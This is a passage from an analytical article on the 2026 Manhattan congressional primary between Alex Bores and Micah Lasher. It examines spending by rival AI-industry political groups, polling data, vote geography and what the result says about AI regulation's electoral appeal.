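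The attacks brought in much more money through these groups than through Bores's own campaign. Larsen, who is also an investor in Anthropic, told the Associated Press that he got involved because OpenAI had threatened to "make examples of candidates" who want regulation. The threat came from Leading the Future, not from OpenAI as a company. NOTUS reported that Public First, which was set up explicitly to counter Leading the Future, had pledged $50 million for the midterms, half as much as its rival. Jobs and Democracy PAC put about four-fifths of its independent spending for the whole election into this primary. Its next largest sum was $1.62 million, for Representative Valerie Foushee.

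Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the rivalry began earlier and that investors created Leading the Future because Anthropic was promoting state AI laws. He may be right about the origins of the two networks, but that doesn't explain why so much of Public First's money went to Bores. Leading the Future had made Bores its test case, which gave Public First a strong reason to help him win.

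### Anthropic's $20 million

In February, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of Public First. Anthropic said the gift could not fund federal election activity, which would rule out advertisements for Bores. But Public First Action gave about $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the committee that bought most of those advertisements.

Both facts can be true if the nonprofit used other donors' money for elections. Carson told the Associated Press that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything, which would have been enough. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group's organisers credited the late surge to a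 backlash against the super PACs attacking candidates who favour regulation.

Even with the restriction, Anthropic's gift could have helped Bores indirectly. If it paid for lobbying and advertisements about legislation, Public First Action could spend more of its other money on candidates. Anthropic did not buy the $15 million of advertising for Bores, but it is reasonable to say that its gift made that advertising easier to afford.

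Individual Anthropic employees faced no such restriction. Ziegler provided $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC had raised by the end of March, and Jan Leike, another Anthropic employee, gave $100,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

### The candidate of AI money

Leading the Future used its opponents' spending as a new line of attack. Josh Vlasto said the super PAC had predicted "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and the "dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions to elect Bores. Dark money is political spending by groups that do not have to name their donors. The prediction came true, though the super PAC had done a lot to bring that money into the race.

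Lasher and Schlossberg took up the charge and called Bores the candidate of AI and crypto money. In a debate, Schlossberg told him, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," and said the fight had nothing to do with standing up to Trump's donors. The attack was effective because a voter could dislike the super PAC Leading the Future as much as Bores did and still ask why other technology investors were spending so much on him.

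Lasher was less independent of wealthy donors than the attack implied. Bloomberg, a billionaire for whom he had once worked, spent about $10 million to support him, more than Think Big spent against Bores. But that money did not come from companies or investors with a direct stake in AI rules, so Lasher could still say that he owed nothing to the AI industry.

Bores answered that the race had begun with AI donors pledging $10 million to stop him, and that "everyone who supports AI regulation and safety", from teachers to technology workers, had then taken the other side. He told the Associated Press that the fight was "one ideology versus another", not a contest between companies. Carson similarly described "two philosophical movements", both with wealthy supporters.

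There is good evidence for this. Jobs and Democracy PAC and its allies favoured stricter rules, and many of Bores's donors had backed him for that reason before the super PAC appeared. Federal law also barred him from directing what independent groups did. But to accept the answer, voters had to learn which technology money was on which side and believe that a company might sincerely want rules for its own industry. The answer also fitted badly with advertising that presented the race as one man against the industry. One pro-Bores commercial aired during a debate in which his rivals were asking about his own megadonors. In it, according to Fortune (2026), a robotic voice introduced itself as the super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores".

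Bores's anti-industry message still described how the race began, but it became misleading about the contest as a whole. On election night he said a handful of oligarchs had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of him. Filings show $8.16 million in spending against him. He did not mention the spending in his favor, which WYSU put at about $21 million. Lasher could use a simpler version of the message. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," he told the two big AI companies in his victory speech.

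## What the polls and the primary result show

### The polls

Bores had 9 to 20 per cent in the four public polls from February 2026, and 20 to 26 per cent in four from May. Several of the sponsors had a stake in the results. Public Policy Polling's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026) had him in first place in late February, with 20 per cent. Public First Action paid for that poll, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Two other polls from almost the same days had him on 11 per cent. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) is based on one of them, which Conway's campaign commissioned. Leading the Future commissioned the other from Schoen Cooperman Research, according to West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*.

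Chance would very rarely produce a nine-point gap between samples of 608 and 500 people, so the pollsters probably reached different kinds of voters. Public Policy Polling contacted two-thirds of its respondents by text message and the rest by landline, while GQR telephoned all of its respondents. In the Public Policy Polling survey, Bores had 31 per cent among voters aged 45 or under and 10 per cent among those over 65, so a slightly younger sample would have raised his total noticeably.

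Later polls came from Hart Research Associates (*NY 12 CD Primary Survey*, 2026), the Democratic firm Tavern Research, and Emerson College Polling (2026), which worked for the television station PIX11. Honan (2026) addressed *Polling Results* to a group interested in the rebuilding of Penn Station. Figures in the table are percentages, except for the sample sizes.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sponsor | Likely voters | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
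|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen Cooperman | 4–9 February | Not listed | 300 | 9 | 8 | 23 | 33 |
| Schoen Cooperman | 22–25 February | Leading the Future | 300 | 11 | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| Public Policy Polling | 26–27 February | Public First Action | 608 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 30 |
| GQR | 25 February–2 March | Conway's campaign | 500 | 11 | 11 | 25 | 33 |
| Hart Research Associates | 9–13 March | Not listed | 404 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 28 |
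| Honan | 16–22 April | Grand Penn Community Alliance | 300 | 19 | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| Hart Research Associates | 6–9 May | Not listed | 400 | 21 | 20 | 17 | 28 |
| GQR | 12–14 May | Not listed | 500 | 26 | 23 | 14 | 20, including other candidates |
| Tavern Research | 11–15 May | Not listed | 910 | 20 | 16 | 17 | 28 |
| Emerson College Polling | 16–17 May | PIX11 | 425 | 20 | 22 | 11 | 32 |

After the vote, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC Leading the Future got involved. He may be right, but there appears to be no public poll from before 17 November 2025, when the super PAC named Bores as its target. The earliest one, from February 2026, had Bores on 9 per cent. By then the super PAC had been campaigning against him for almost three months, and its Palantir advertisement had just started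 running. Lasher had 8 per cent in the same poll, so a low starting point would not have been unique to Bores.

### The count

Lasher won with 41,940 votes (38.9 per cent) to Bores's 37,637 (34.9 per cent), a margin of 4,303. Schlossberg, who had led most of the early polls, finished with 11,719 (10.9 per cent). Nina Schwalbe, a public health scientist who had raised far less money than the others, received 7,819 votes and beat Conway, who had raised the most. The certified total was 107,890 votes.

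Lasher's margin came from the West Side, where he led Bores by 6,293 votes in Assembly districts 67 and 69. Bores led by 1,990 votes across the rest of the congressional district. Each man carried the Assembly district he represented, but Lasher won the 69th by 15.2 points and Bores won the 73rd by only 2.3. Lasher took many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to win. Bores did best in neighbourhoods with younger residents and carried Kips Bay, Midtown and Hudson Yards.

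Candidates from the East and West Sides had also competed for this seat in 2022. A new map had put Nadler, the West Side's congressman, in the same district as Carolyn Maloney, who had represented the East Side for almost as long. Nadler won that primary with more than twice Maloney's share of the vote. In 2026 Nadler endorsed Lasher and Maloney endorsed Bores. Bores lost by a much smaller margin than Maloney had in 2022, although he was not running against a sitting congressman.

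Age probably mattered as well. Shortly before the vote, a poll of 416 Democrats aged 50 and over in the district, commissioned by AARP (2026), the lobby group for older Americans, found Lasher leading Bores by 32 per cent to 21. In a separate article, AARP (2026) expected this age group to cast 65 to 75 per cent of the primary vote. If that forecast was right and undecided voters split evenly, Bores must have led by roughly 9 to 17 points among people under 50, and he needed more of them to vote. Gothamist put turnout in the district at 19 per cent, about 13 points lower than in 2025, when the city was choosing a mayor.

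### What the attacks did to Bores

Bores's defeat is weak evidence that supporting AI safety laws puts voters off, since Lasher, whom they preferred, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The super PAC Leading the Future didn't act as though the law was unpopular either, since it turned to Palantir after its first advertisement. Bores had warned that Congress would take his defeat as proof that regulating AI ends careers, which was the lesson Leading the Future had wanted other politicians to draw.

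The law may still have lost Bores votes indirectly, by making him a target. In the two polls that asked voters for their opinions of the candidates, Bores and Lasher had equal positive ratings, at 25 per cent each in the Public Policy Polling survey and 37 per cent each in the Hart Research Associates survey. Bores's negative ratings were higher, at 19 and 17 per cent, against 9 and 6 per cent for Lasher. In the Public Policy Polling survey, 56 per cent said that what they had recently heard about Bores was mostly negative, and 9 per cent said mostly positive.

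At that point Transformer counted $1.95 million in advertising against Bores and about $600,000 in his favour, so the attacks are the most likely cause of the gap. The gap was wider than the final margin, though many of the people who disliked him in March might never have voted for him. Each side also spent most of its money after the ratings were taken.

Calvin drew the opposite conclusion from the race, telling Axios that the backlash against the super PAC "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". In March, Brad Carson of Public First had similarly credited the attacks with putting Bores in the lead. Bores thought the advertisements were helping voters recognise his name, according to West Side Spirit.

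If the attacks lifted Bores, his support should have grown faster than that of rivals whom the super PAC left alone, but Lasher's grew about as much. The best check is to compare polls by the same firm. Between March and May, Bores rose by two points in Hart's polls and Lasher by six. In GQR's, Bores rose by 15 and Lasher by 12, though both gains must partly reflect the smaller number of undecided voters in the second poll. Between Emerson's mid-May poll and election day, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 17.

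One result from Hart's March poll supports Calvin's view. Among voters who knew all four main candidates, Bores led Lasher by 38 per cent to 24, which suggests he did well once people had heard of everyone. But 57 per cent of the sample did not know Lasher's name or were unsure of it, so this group contained at most about 170 people. People who knew all four candidates in March also follow politics unusually closely. In the same poll, 53 per cent had heard nothing about Bores in the previous few weeks, despite the super PAC's spending.

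The political scientist John Mollenkopf told Gothamist that Hell's Kitchen, Chelsea and Hudson Yards were "Google land", full of young technology workers who probably knew about Bores's background and the super PACs. Bores won most of Hell's Kitchen, which is consistent with that explanation, but precinct totals can't distinguish people who voted on AI from young people who supported him for other reasons.

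The attacks more plausibly helped Bores by attracting money to support him than by creating sympathy. He and Lasher were the only candidates with $10 million or more of outside support, and they finished first and second, while better-funded campaigns without it collapsed. This is uncertain, though, because donors prefer candidates who already look able to win.

### A winner who backed the same law

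Before the vote, NOTUS presented the primary as a test of whether voters cared about AI. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told NOTUS that a Bores victory would "embolden a lot of people to take a stronger regulatory stance against AI". He was probably right about how politicians would have reacted. But Bores's defeat did not give them a reason to take a weaker stance, because the winner had also supported the RAISE Act. Axios made this point the day after the primary.

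No public survey seems to have measured how much AI influenced the district's vote. The closest is AARP's poll of older Democrats, in which 49 per cent chose threats to democracy as the issue that mattered most to their vote, followed by the cost of living with 9 per cent. AI was not among the options. The published questionnaires from Public Policy Polling and Hart contain no question about AI either, even though a network that exists to promote AI regulation paid for the Public Policy Polling survey.

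National evidence suggests that few voters put AI first. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), only 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters named it the top priority for Congress. Those voters lived in competitive congressional districts, which are very different from Manhattan. They could also choose only one priority, and an issue that almost nobody ranks first can still decide how people vote when two candidates are similar.

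Bores and Lasher agreed on most other issues, which gave AI an unusually good chance to matter in this race. But they also agreed on much of AI policy. They differed in emphasis and experience, since Bores had written the RAISE Act and put AI at the centre of his campaign. The result is weak evidence that this was not enough to beat a well-connected rival with a similar position, and it is hardly evidence about regulation itself.

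### Endorsements and home ground

Lasher's local advantages explain the result more directly. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him on 9 February, according to Ballotpedia (2026). Governor Hochul, who had weakened the RAISE Act, also endorsed him, as did Michael Bloomberg, the city comptroller Mark Levine and two candidates who had left the race. Lasher built up his lead in Nadler's old territory, as would be expected if these connections decided the primary.

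Endorsements from officeholders favoured Lasher, especially on the West Side, but Bores also had substantial support. Besides Maloney, he had the backing of Representative Pat Ryan and much of organised labour, including the city's main teachers' union, the municipal workers' union District Council 37 and the state AFL-CIO.

Nadler's support also took time to show in the polls. More than two weeks after his endorsement, Lasher was still on 6 and 11 per cent in two of the three late-February polls. By April, he had reached 28 per cent in Honan's poll. Transformer noted in March that prediction markets already had Lasher far ahead. Traders favored him before most of the AI money arrived, perhaps because they expected West Side voters to follow Nadler once they started paying attention.

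Some establishment-backed candidates lost in New York that day. In the neighbouring 10th district, Brad Lander beat the sitting congressman, Dan Goldman, by more than 30 points, and left-wing candidates won in the 7th and 13th. Lasher faced no equivalent challenge in the 12th. Mayor Mamdani endorsed nobody there, and Bores was not the candidate of the left. In February, Bores had about as much support among people who had voted for Andrew Cuomo for mayor as among Mamdani's voters.

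Nobody can separate the effects of Nadler's endorsement, Lasher's neighbourhood ties and Bloomberg's $10 million, because all three helped Lasher, often with the same voters. Together they explain the geography of the vote better than any explanation based on AI. The Palantir attacks may also have had an effect, since in a race this close several factors could each have changed the winner.

### After the vote

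Bores conceded at a party near Gramercy Park, where he congratulated Lasher and told supporters that "we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten" (City & State, 2026). He remained in the Assembly, where his term runs to the end of 2026.

Leading the Future did not claim the result as a victory. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin thought this restraint showed that the super PAC knew it had not caused the defeat. That may be true, but a group that had attacked a Democrat over his ties to ICE had other reasons not to celebrate publicly. In an article on Encode AI's website, Calvin also argued that the money spent for Bores had undermined the plan to intimidate other lawmakers.

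Public First had prepared for either outcome, since Carson had praised Lasher's record on AI before the vote. But it still lost the race on which it had spent the most. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers had wanted to be able to say "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion". He thought it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. By late June, AI groups had spent over $50 million on 35 elections and had achieved little.

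Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had openly criticised AI super PACs, won his race for the Utah Senate on the same day as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. His win suggests that supporting AI regulation does not have to end a political career, even in Trump's party, but the comparison with Bores is loose because a state legislative race involves far less money and attention.

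Lasher won the general election on 3 November with more than 70 per cent of the vote, as any Democratic nominee in the district would have expected. The wider midterm results could not easily settle how to interpret the June primary, which Kovacevich had described as the only election up to then in which both AI networks fought over the same seat.
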